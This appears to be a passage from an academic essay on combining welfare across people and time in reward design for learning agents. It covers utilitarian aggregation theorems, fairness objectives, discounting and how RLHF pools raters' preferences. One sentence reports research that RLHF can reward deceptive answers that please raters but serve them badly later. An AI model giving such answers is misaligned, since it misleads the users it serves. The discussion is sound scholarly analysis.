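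A shared reward may also have nothing to do with welfare. Suppose every robot in a warehouse team receives 1 whenever any of them delivers a parcel. Each robot would give up its own deliveries if that raised the team's total, and in this respect it resembles a utilitarian. But the total counts only parcels, so it would not fall if the robots injured workers. Even the utilitarian agents in Tennant and colleagues' games added up points that benefited nobody.

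### What the designers have to put in

The same learning methods can serve very different moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) represents utilitarian and rule-based theories as separate functions, each of which scores an action and its immediate result, much as a reward function does. Under each theory, the best policy maximizes the sum of that theory's scores over time. To make an agent utilitarian, designers therefore have to choose the right function, and a theorem specifies which functions qualify.

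Kulkarni and Neth, in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020), consider an agent that makes decisions for a group. The state is a profile, meaning a list of how much each option is worth to each person at the moment, and the agent's action is to pick an option. The profile can change from step to step, partly because of what the agent picks. The reward function R(U, x) gives a number for picking option x when the profile is U. They prove that this function ranks the options in every profile by the sum of people's utilities if and only if it meets four conditions:

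- Pareto: if x is better than y for everyone, x has the higher reward.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of x and y depends only on what x and y are worth to each person, and not on what other options are worth.
- Invariance to permitted rescaling: the ranking stays the same if someone multiplies everybody's numbers by the same positive amount, or adds a constant to all of one person's numbers.
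- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if people swap their lists of numbers.

The proof turns the reward function into a ranking, on which x is at least as good as y whenever R(U, x) ≥ R(U, y). Because rewards are ordinary numbers, the ranking is complete and transitive. The four conditions on rewards become conditions on the ranking, and d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem then implies that the ranking must order options by a sum. Conversely, it is easy to check that a sum meets all four conditions.

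Majority voting can violate transitivity when there are three or more options. Suppose the designers wanted the robot to follow a majority vote among Ann, Bob and their neighbour Carol. Ann ranks the plans A, B, C from best to worst, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carol ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards to the three plans can match those preferences. With only two options, this cycle can't occur and majority voting meets all four conditions, so the theorem applies only when there are at least three options.

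It also needs a slightly stronger Pareto condition than the one Kulkarni and Neth give. Their condition applies only when one option is better for everyone, so a reward function could still break ties between equal totals by ranking plans alphabetically. Requiring equal rewards for options that are equally good for each person rules this out.

The robot's three plans show how a reward function can fail each condition separately. Each two-day plan is treated as a single option. The first is worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Bob, the second is worth 6 to Ann and 5 to Bob, and the third is worth 6 to each.

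| Reward for a plan | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 6 | 2 | Pareto |
| Sum of relative scores, with each person's best plan at 1 and worst at 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Welfare of the worse-off person | 2 | 5 | 6 | Invariance to permitted rescaling |
| Ten times Ann's welfare plus Bob's | 102 | 65 | 66 | Anonymity |
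| Ann's welfare plus Bob's | 12 | 11 | 12 | None |

The task counter would rank Plan A above Plan C even if both people much preferred C. The relative scores put A above B, but if Plan C became much worse for Ann, falling from 6 to −10, her score for B would rise from 0 to 0.8. B would then overtake A by 1.55 to 1, although neither plan had changed for anyone. Judging by the worse-off person fails because adding a constant to Bob's numbers can change who is worse off. In the fourth row, swapping Ann's and Bob's numbers changes the rewards to 30, 56 and 66, which puts Plan A last.

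A designer could train the robot on any of these five functions with the learning rule that Tennant and colleagues used. The rule takes the reward as a single number, r, and does not use how r depends on Ann's or Bob's welfare. The algorithm therefore imposes none of the four conditions, and a reward function meets them only if its designers or its training data make it do so.

The conditions fix only the order of the options within each profile, so the designers could still use the square root or the cube of a positive total, and that choice can matter once the robot adds up rewards over time. The designers also have to measure everyone's welfare in a common unit, since the theorem takes the numbers in the profile as given, and decide who is in the group. A robot whose reward is Ann's welfare plus Bob's can meet every condition for a group of two even if its vacuuming keeps Carol awake all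 night.

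## Adding over people and over time together

Suppose the care robot's designers have settled who belongs to the group and how to measure everyone's welfare, so that each day's reward combines Ann's welfare with Bob's. The robot then adds up the daily rewards. This combines the welfare in the grid twice, first across people and then over time, and the order can matter.

With plain sums it doesn't, and Plan A comes to 12 either way. But many people care about how welfare is distributed as well as how much of it there is. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a family of social welfare functions with an adjustable degree of concern for distribution:

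f(x, p) = ((x₁^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the function is the average, which ranks options the same way the sum does if the number of people is fixed. As p falls, low values count for more. At p = 0 the function becomes the geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, and at minus infinity it becomes the minimum.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum across people each day, then add the days | 12 | 11 | 12 |
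| Add each person's days, then sum across people | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Geometric mean each day, then add the days | 4.47 | 5.48 | 0 |
| Add each person's days, then take the geometric mean | 4.47 | 5.48 | 6 |
| Minimum each day, then add the days | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Add each person's days, then take the minimum | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Plan C gives Ann a long outing on the first day and Bob one on the second. It ranks last if designers apply the minimum every day and first if they apply it to the two-day totals. Neither ranking is a mistake. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, a guide for engineers who automate services such as power grids and buses, call the two approaches "welfarism at every time" and "welfarism over time". They think the first is easier to defend to someone who wants to know why her lights are off when her neighbour's are on. The second lets people accept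 a bad hour in return for a better day.

A small change in p can greatly change which policy is best, so Kim and colleagues compute a small set of policies that contains a reasonably good one for every p. In a simulated health programme that had to decide which patients to contact, three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60% of the best possible score.

### Snapshots and lives

Broome describes the same choice using his diagram of persons and times. The snapshot approach divides the diagram into vertical slices, valuing everyone's welfare at each time and then combining these values across times. The people approach divides it into horizontal slices, valuing each life and then combining these values across lives. The snapshot approach works only if times are separable, meaning that each time has its own value and these values together determine the value of the whole. If a reward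 depends only on people's current welfare, adding it up over time is a snapshot valuation.

Broome objects that snapshots ignore how long people live. Suppose a community always has two members, each with a welfare of 5 a year. In one version everyone lives for 80 years, and in the other everyone lives for 40 and a new person replaces anyone who dies. Every snapshot shows two people at 5, so a robot whose reward is the total of current welfare gets 10 a year in both versions and has no reason to prefer the longer lives. A robot rewarded for the welfare of the worst-off member gets 5 a year in both, so it has no reason to prefer them either.

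Broome's complete utilitarian, who adds up every cell in the grid, would also rank the two versions equally. She counts a death without a replacement as a loss, because it leaves less welfare in later snapshots, but she is indifferent between a person living on and a new person taking over at the same level of welfare. Designers who reward the undiscounted sum of current welfare build in this view, even if they haven't thought about it.

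Someone could defend the view by holding that personal identity doesn't matter at all, so nothing is lost when a new person takes over. This goes further than Parfit, who argued that identity matters less than we suppose. Broome grants that philosophical arguments might lead to the stronger claim, but he doesn't review them and rejects the claim as implausible. His case therefore rests on the intuition that a longer life is better than two short ones, which a convinced follower of Parfit may not share.

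A less drastic response keeps the snapshots but counts longevity in each one. Life expectancy is part of a person's health, so perhaps it belongs in her welfare at every moment. Broome calls this "dispersion" because it spreads the value of a long life across its moments. It gives the right answer about the 80-year lives, since each snapshot of that community now scores higher.

Evaluating a community by snapshots fails when some people live longer than others. Suppose two communities each have two members at any time. In the first, everyone lives for two years. In the second, one member is always someone who lives for three years and the other is always someone who lives for one. If we score each snapshot by adding the life spans of the people in it, both communities always score 4. But over six years the first community has six members and the second has eight, so the second divides the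 same twelve years of living into more lives that are shorter on average. Broome thinks anyone who values longevity must prefer the first.

The method goes wrong because long-lived people appear in more snapshots. A three-year life adds a bonus of 3 in each of three years, or 9 altogether, while a two-year life adds 4 and a one-year life adds 1. The bonuses total 6 × 4 = 24 in the first community and (2 × 9) + (6 × 1) = 24 in the second. Counting only the years a person still has ahead of her doesn't help. Broome accepts that someone might invent a better way of dispersing the value, though he doubts it.

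Designers can instead deduct a fixed amount, ν, from the reward at each birth. The first community then loses 6ν and the second loses 8ν, so the robot prefers the first. This deduction amounts to Broome's neutral level from *Weighing Lives*, applied at birth. But a birth is a change from one time to the next, so the reward no longer depends on current welfare alone.

Broome concludes that the benefit of a longer life doesn't fall at any particular time. He doesn't think this matters for making decisions, because we can compare whole distributions without dividing their value among times. A learning agent's rewards, by contrast, have to arrive at particular steps, even if the only one comes at the end, and someone has to work out what they should depend on.

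### When the best action depends on the past

Suppose the designers want the robot to be fair over the whole episode, so they use the generalized Gini welfare function. This function sorts people's totals from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. With two people and weights of 2 and 1, welfare is twice the lower total plus the higher one. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under this function, the best action in a state can depend on how the agent has shared out rewards so far.

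In the care robot version of their example, the robot has time for one last job, which will add 1 to either Ann's total or Bob's.

| Totals so far | Score after helping Ann | Score after helping Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 10, Bob 2 | 2 × 2 + 11 = 15 | 2 × 3 + 10 = **16** |
| Ann 2, Bob 10 | 2 × 3 + 10 = **16** | 2 × 2 + 11 = 15 |

The robot's position, its battery and the remaining jobs are the same in both rows. If its policy depends only on those things, it will treat the two cases alike, so it can't be right in both. A robot that maximizes the plain sum doesn't have this problem, because the total is 13 whatever it does.

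The remedy is to add each person's running total to the state. Let R be the list of totals so far, r the list of what each person gets from the current step, and f the social welfare function. The reward for the step is

f(R + r) − f(R)

Like the earlier rewards for changes in utility, these rewards add up to the final value minus the starting one, f(final totals) − f(0). The problem is again to maximize a sum of Markov rewards, so the usual training methods apply. If f is the minimum, the rewards are 1 each day under Plan A, 2.5 each day under Plan B, and 0 on the first day and 6 on the second under Plan C. The returns are 2, 5 and 6, as in the last row of the earlier table.

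Siddique and colleagues used this construction to make trained agents fairer without retraining them. They trained a second network to estimate how each action would affect the final score, given the totals so far, and then shifted each agent's action probabilities towards the actions with higher estimates. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted agents kept the two populations more even than any other method did, while their total reward stayed competitive.

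A simulated farm with four crops gave less encouraging results. One agent had earned almost everything from a single crop. The adjustment raised its total reward from 700 to 804, but its reward from the least-harvested crop was still only 0.03. An agent trained for the Gini function from the start earned 52 from its least-harvested crop, but only 483 in total. With a different learning algorithm, however, the agent trained for fairness got nothing from its least-harvested crop, so a fair objective did not guarantee a fair result.

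### Letting the past fade

Running totals can also become unwieldy. If a day adds between 0 and 6 to a person's total, in steps of 0.5, there are 12,001 possible totals for each person after 1,000 days, and about 144 million combinations for two people. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the agent gradually forget. Each person's total becomes a memory, Z, which the agent updates at every step by

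Z_t = γ_p × Z_{t−1} + u_t

where u_t is what the person gets now and γ_p is a discount on the past. When γ_p is 0, the agent considers only the present, and when it is 1, the agent remembers everything. For anything in between, Z can never exceed the largest possible u divided by 1 − γ_p. With γ_p = 0.9 and at most 6 a day, that limit is 60, however long the robot runs.

Forgetting also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Ann lives alone for ten days and has an outing worth 1 every day. Bob then moves in, and from then on the robot can take only one of them out each day. A robot that remembers every outing and favours whoever has the lower total will take Bob out for the next ten days. Kumar and Yeoh think this could be unfair to Ann, since her outings took nothing from Bob. With γ_p = 0.9, Ann's remembered total is 6.5 when Bob arrives and then shrinks, so Bob gets five outings in a row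 before Ann's next turn.

In the experiments, an agent handed out two items at a time among ten people, two of whom always stood to gain more than most of the others. Agents that tracked full totals learned to be fair when episodes lasted up to about 500 steps. At 10,000 steps they did no better than agents with no memory, while agents that discounted the past still learned to share fairly.

Kumar and Yeoh call discounting a practical necessity, which seems too strong for some measures of fairness. Under the minimum or the Gini function, only the gaps between people affect the best action. Totals of 1,010 and 1,002 lead to the same choice as totals of 10 and 2, so an agent could store the gap of 8 instead of the totals. Gaps stay small while the agent is being fair. The moral case for discounting the past is also incomplete. Kumar and Yeoh cite evidence that people care less about distant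 events and forgive old wrongs more readily, but someone whom the robot neglected for years might reasonably say that she still has a claim.

### Fair chances and fair results

An agent's designers combine welfare over possible outcomes as well as across people and over time. Hall and colleagues point out that the order of these three operations matters unless the social welfare function is a weighted sum. They illustrate this with a task that two people must get done twice. Each time, either one person does it alone and bears a burden of 10, or they share it and each bears a burden of 8. Suppose Ann and Bob face the task on two successive days, and the designers judge by the larger of the two people's burdens, so lower scores are better.

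| What the designers apply the rule to | Share it both days | Ann one day, Bob the next | Toss a coin each day | Toss once for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each day's expected costs | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Each day's actual costs | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected two-day totals | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual two-day totals | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The scores in the second and fourth rows are averages over the coin tosses. The 15 is the average for two separate tosses, which are equally likely to give one person both days, for a cost of 20, or each person one day, for a cost of 10. Beforehand, each person expects a total of 10, so the third row doesn't reflect the risk. If the designers judged by the sum of both people's costs, every row would read 32, 20, 20, 20.

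The last two rows correspond to two objectives in reinforcement learning, the welfare of expected returns and the expected welfare of returns. Kim and colleagues recommend the expected welfare of returns when the result of a single run is what matters, and the welfare of expected returns when the agent will run many times and rewards will accumulate. The second recommendation makes sense if every run affects the same people, because a person who loses in one run can gain in another. If each run affects different people, good average returns do not compensate those who lose.

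A reward function can express the expected welfare of returns if the state includes running totals, but it can't express the welfare of expected returns, however much history the state contains. If Ann does the task on both days, the larger expected total is 20, and it is also 20 if Bob does. If a coin toss decides which of them does both days, the larger expected total is 10, so the toss scores better than either of its possible results. Under any reward function, the expected return of the toss is the average of the returns of its two results, so it can't be higher than both. Preferring the toss violates the independence axiom, as does the preference about entering Bob's bedroom at most half the time.

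Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by several expected returns, one for each person or goal. They prove that if any single Markov reward function produces the same ranking as such a rule, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. They describe this as an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem. It means that no single Markov reward function can rank policies by the expected return of whoever is worst off, unless the same person is worst off under every policy. Nor can one give one goal absolute priority over another, except in trivial cases.

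Engineers can still find good policies for such rules with other methods. Hall and colleagues directly calculate how often the agent should take each action in each state. For the minimum, this calculation is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

The two objectives are easy to confuse. Siddique and colleagues argue that fairness requires maximizing the welfare of expected returns, but the rewards in their construction add up to the expected welfare of returns. The two are equal when nothing is random. Otherwise, under the Gini function, the expected welfare of returns can be lower than the welfare of expected returns but never higher, so their agents were maximizing a lower bound on the stated objective.

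The choice affected the results of a simulation by Hall and colleagues of a bus company with 13 buses, a busy city and a quieter suburb. The company judged each plan by the smaller of the two areas' gains from its spare buses over a week. Plans based on expected totals nearly equalized the gains in a typical week, but left a large gap when demand in the city happened to be high every day. A plan based on actual totals compensated whichever area had fallen behind, so the gap at the end of the week was much smaller. Requiring equal gains every day left both areas with less over the week than they could have had.

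### Rewards that agree every day but not over time

Designers who have no concern for distribution and simply want the greatest total can still go wrong. Kulkarni and Neth's theorem lets them use the day's total welfare, its square root or its square, because all three rank single days in the same order. The three part company once the robot adds up two days:

| Daily totals | Sum of totals | Sum of square roots | Sum of squares |
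|---|---|---|---|
| 9, then 1 | 10 | 4 | **82** |
| 5, then 5 | 10 | **4.47** | 50 |

A robot rewarded with the square root of each day's total welfare will give up some welfare to make the days more even, while one rewarded with the square will give some up to make them less even. No comparison of options within one day could reveal these preferences about distribution over time. The choice of reward also affects how the robots treat risk. Given a choice between a certain total of 5 and an even chance of 9 or 1, the first robot takes the certain 5, the second takes the gamble, and a robot rewarded with the total itself is indifferent.

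Hall and colleagues note the same problem with Nash welfare, which engineers often maximize by adding logarithms instead of multiplying. The two formulas give the same ranking on any one day, but they can give different rankings when the daily results are added up, so switching between them changes the goal. Suppose Ann and Bob either both have 3 on one day and 1 on the next, or both have 2 on each day. The daily products add up to 9 + 1 = 10 in the first case and 4 + 4 = 8 in the second, so the first case ranks higher. The logarithms add up to 2.20 and 2.77, so the second ranks higher.

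### People who discount at different rates

So far, tomorrow's welfare has counted for as much as today's, or the robot has applied one discount to everybody. But people differ in how patient they are, and a robot that serves several of them may have to combine different discount rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, begins with a single agent that has two goals, work and play. Each day it does one or the other. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums:

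| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same four options with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts work, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis calls this the Procrastinator's Peril.

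Replanning can cause similar trouble without any difference in discount rates. In a simulated power network, Hall and colleagues had a controller minimize the largest total cost any household would bear over the coming hours. Its plan gave one household no power from the grid at first and made up for it later. Such controllers carry out only the first step of each plan before making a new one, so the household might never receive the power planned for later.

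Pitis proves that the conflict between discount rates is unavoidable under some plausible conditions. Each person's preferences and the robot's must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The robot must be indifferent whenever everyone else is, and its preferences today about what to do tomorrow must match those it will have tomorrow. The method of combining people's preferences must work whatever those preferences are and give each person some influence. By Harsanyi's theorem, the robot then values a plan by a weighted sum of the plan's values for Ann and Bob.

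The core of the proof is short. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂, the two people's discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and the robot's γ. Compare two futures that start tomorrow, after the same action today. Measured tomorrow, the first future is better for Ann by d₁ and better for Bob by d₂. Discounting each person's gain at that person's own rate gives a difference today of

w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂

But the robot can also work out tomorrow's difference first and then apply its own discount:

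γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

The two must be equal. If the futures differ only for Ann, so that d₂ is 0, then γ = γ₁. If they differ only for Bob, then γ = γ₂. So no such robot is possible unless Ann and Bob have the same discount factor.

Pitis avoids this problem by multiplying each goal's weight by its discount factor every day. After a day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Starting work is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work, as it had planned. The rewards now depend on the past, but adding one number per goal to the state makes them Markov again.

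This restores consistency, but it shifts weight towards whoever discounts the future less. If Ann's discount factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5 and their weights start out equal, then after ten days Bob's weight is about 0.3% of Ann's. A plan that was impartial from the standpoint of the first day now serves Ann almost exclusively. Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, which pulls the weights part of the way back towards their starting values at each step. Later preferences then keep some influence, though the agent may no longer stick exactly to its original plan.

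A utilitarian might reject the problem. Sidgwick's axiom of prudence rules out discounting Bob's welfare merely because it comes later, however impatient he is. Pitis leaves open the possibility of an "objective" time preference that would apply to everyone. Such a preference would remove the conflict, but a robot that adopted it would have to overrule Bob about the timing of good things in his own life. Overruling him is easier to justify if the robot's job is to maximize his welfare than if it is to do what he wants.

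Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, accept people's discount rates as they are and look for the plan with the greatest sum of discounted payoffs, judged from the start. In their example, two partners own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. At any time they can expand it, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million each in every later year. The patient partner has a discount factor of 2/3 and the impatient one has a discount factor of 1/3. Their payoffs, in millions, depend on how long they wait:

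| Years before expanding | Patient partner | Impatient partner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The patient partner wants to expand at once and the impatient one never wants to, but the sum is greatest if they wait exactly two years. Both receive the same money every year, so they disagree only because one is more patient than the other. An agent that repeated the calculation each year would always find it best to wait two more years, and would never expand. To carry out the plan, it has to count the years. If it can't, the best it can do is decide at random each year whether to expand. If it expands with a probability of one in four each year, the expected sum is 13.67.

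Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best memoryless strategy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. When memory is allowed, they prove that the best strategy needs only the current state and a count of the steps so far, and that a computer can find one quickly unless two people's discount factors are very close together. In one example with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the calculation has to extend 762 steps ahead.

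The algorithm first finds the best policy for the most patient person, breaking any ties by the preferences of the next most patient person, and so on down the list. It then calculates how long it can be worth departing from that policy to benefit the others, whose future rewards lose weight faster. After that point, the agent follows the most patient person's policy permanently.

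## The sum over users in language-model training

The robot's designers chose to combine Ann's welfare with Bob's and wrote a formula to do it. Chatbot training can sum across people without anyone writing such a formula, because the training data come from many people and the training objective is an average over the data.

### Training from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into a useful assistant, engineers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

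1. People called raters read a prompt and two possible answers, and choose the answer they prefer.
2. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second model, which gives each answer a score, r.
3. The language model answers a large set of prompts, and training adjusts it to raise its average score.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which says that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

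1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores correspond to an even split among raters, and a gap of 1 to about 73% preferring the higher-scoring answer. In the third step, the objective is

average over prompts of r(prompt, answer) − λ × (distance from the original model)

where λ sets the size of a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This is what the training aims at, whatever the trained model itself comes to pursue.

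In language-model training, one prompt and one answer usually make up an episode, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model writes its answer piece by piece, but the reward model scores the answer as a whole, and engineers usually apply no discount, so the return is a single reward with nothing to add over time. Conversations with several turns can reintroduce a sum over time, but the standard setup averages rewards over prompts written by different people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that most of the prompts for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, came from outside users of the company's models.

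### Nine prompts from Ann and one from Bob

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on ten prompts, nine from Ann and one from Bob, and the chatbot has to use the same style for everyone. Style A suits Ann slightly better, and Style B suits Bob much better.

| | Score on each of Ann's prompts | Score on Bob's prompt | Average over prompts | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.55** | 0.35 |
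| Style B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | **0.70** |

Training will favour Style A. The average counts every prompt equally, so each person's weight depends on how many prompts they supply. With these scores, Style A has the higher average whenever Ann supplies more than eight ninths of the prompts.

A utilitarian could defend this, though it may look unfair to Bob. If each score measures the good that one answer does, Ann receives nine benefits and Bob one. Switching to Style B would lower Ann's total by 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and raise Bob's by only 0.8. Broome's complete utilitarian would also choose Style A. Averaging over people makes more sense if 0.6 and 0.1 describe how well the chatbot serves Ann and Bob overall.

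The utilitarian defence works only if the training prompts match the way people will use the chatbot, and companies often alter the mix. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) reports that OpenAI took at most 200 prompts per user ID for InstructGPT. If Ann had sent 1,800 prompts and Bob 200, this limit would have left 200 from each, and Style B would have won. Someone who sends no prompts has no weight. If Ann asks for help with an unfair complaint about Carol, Carol's interests count only if a rater happens to consider them.

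The weights matter less if the chatbot can tell its users apart. It could then use Style A with Ann and Style B with Bob, which is better than either style alone on both averages. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that chatbots with user accounts already have custom instructions, settings and stored memories to draw on. But a prompt doesn't always reveal what its author needs, and some answers affect people who disagree about them.

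### Pooling the raters

The scores in RLHF come from a model of the raters' choices, not directly from Ann and Bob. The raters may be hired contractors, such as the 40 who worked on InstructGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training on the pooled choices of an unrepresentative group optimizes "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if data is unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. An answer's Borda count, the basis of a well-known voting rule, is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

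Suppose three raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and two others rank them Y, Z, X.

| | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will score Y highest, although three of the five raters prefer X. Without Z among the answers, X would come first. The pooled reward therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Kulkarni and Neth's theorem. In general, it also does not rank answers by the sum of people's utilities.

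An answer's score is still a sum over raters, but each rater contributes the proportion of other answers they rank below it, however much better they think it is. Raters can also gain by lying. If the three who like X best claimed to prefer Z to Y, the average for Y would drop to 40%, and X would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate it have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the raters have high incomes, and that the two possible answers are worth the following amounts to each kind of student:

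| | High-income student | Low-income student | Average utility | Share of raters who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.66** | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.58 | **80%** |

The reward model will score the second answer higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out even though mentioning it has the higher average utility.

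A reward model trained on pooled comparisons can still rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are random noise with the same distribution for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people simply choose whichever answer they prefer, no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't think this is always a drawback, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

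Even a perfect sum of the raters' preferences might not measure welfare, because raters apply the company's criteria. These criteria can also conflict. For example, one of Anthropic's datasets combines choices of the more helpful answer with choices of the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the choices about harm.

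Raters also judge an answer before they know its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can therefore reward inaccurate or deceptive answers that please people immediately but serve them badly later. It proposes simulating an answer's consequences before asking for feedback. RLHF is thus welfarist only to the extent that raters' approval reflects how well people's lives go.

### How far the result can fall short of average utility

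In the Pell Grant example, every rater reliably picks the answer they prefer, so the data don't show how strong anyone's preference is. Real people are less consistent when their preference is weak, so their choices give a reward model some information about strength. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the user's own utilities in place of r. The utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the gap between a user's utilities for two answers is multiplied by a number β, which is the same for everyone. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer.

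RLHF fits a single reward model to all these choices, as if they came from one person, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user". They measure the harm this does by the distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

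Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and there are a hundred possible answers. One answer is worth 1 to 20% of users, who get nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from any other. When users compare the special answer with an ordinary one, the first group picks it 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time. Overall, it wins

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50

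of its comparisons. Comparisons between two ordinary answers also split evenly. If each user makes only one comparison, the data look the same whichever answer is special, so no method can do better than guess. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. The minority cares ten times as much, but nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many possible answers and each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

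(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF does worse, and if the model has to stay close to its starting point, its distortion can grow exponentially with β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is much more favourable to RLHF, which its subtitle describes as "a decent utilitarian aligner". It traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the original model tends to give. It finds that, without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible.

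That description is reasonable if one accepts the model of how people choose. But using the same β for everyone makes people's utilities comparable by assumption. If Ann and Bob choose equally consistently between two answers, the model treats them as having the same amount at stake, although Bob might have less at stake and simply be more decisive. Even with distortion limited to 2.5, a policy may achieve only 40% of the best average utility. The result is therefore good evidence that diversity among users needn't ruin RLHF, but it doesn't show that RLHF maximizes total welfare.

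### Protecting the worst-off group

Some researchers would rather replace the average. MaxMin-RLHF aims to maximize the average reward of the group with the lowest average. Suppose Ann and Bob each represent a group, and the company has a third option, Style C.

| | Ann's group | Bob's group | Average over groups | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Style B | 0.5 | 0.9 | **0.70** | 0.5 |
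| Style C | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.535 | **0.52** |

Choosing the style with the highest score for whichever group is worse off selects Style C. This rule protects Bob's group from Style A, but it also accepts a score 0.35 lower for Bob's group to raise the score of Ann's group by 0.02. It is impartial between groups, and welfarist if the scores measure welfare, but it violates sum-ranking.

The rule also requires information that preference comparisons don't provide. Applying it means comparing levels, as the judge who cares only about the worst-off person must, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores. Anyone who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to decide separately what counts as zero for each group.

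In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set zero utility at what a person would get if the system chose at random between two options. They appeal to Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities, and they specify each person's weight in the formula instead of letting the data determine it. Designers can then limit how badly any person or group may do, with protection of the worst-off as a special case. In the example, if the company weights the groups by usage, at 0.9 and 0.1, but requires a score of at least 0.4 for both, the limit rules out Style A, which has the highest weighted sum. Style B is next, with 0.54 against 0.523 for Style C. The method assumes that utilities are a weighted sum of known features of the options, an assumption that is easier to meet when choosing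 between kidney patients than in open-ended conversation.

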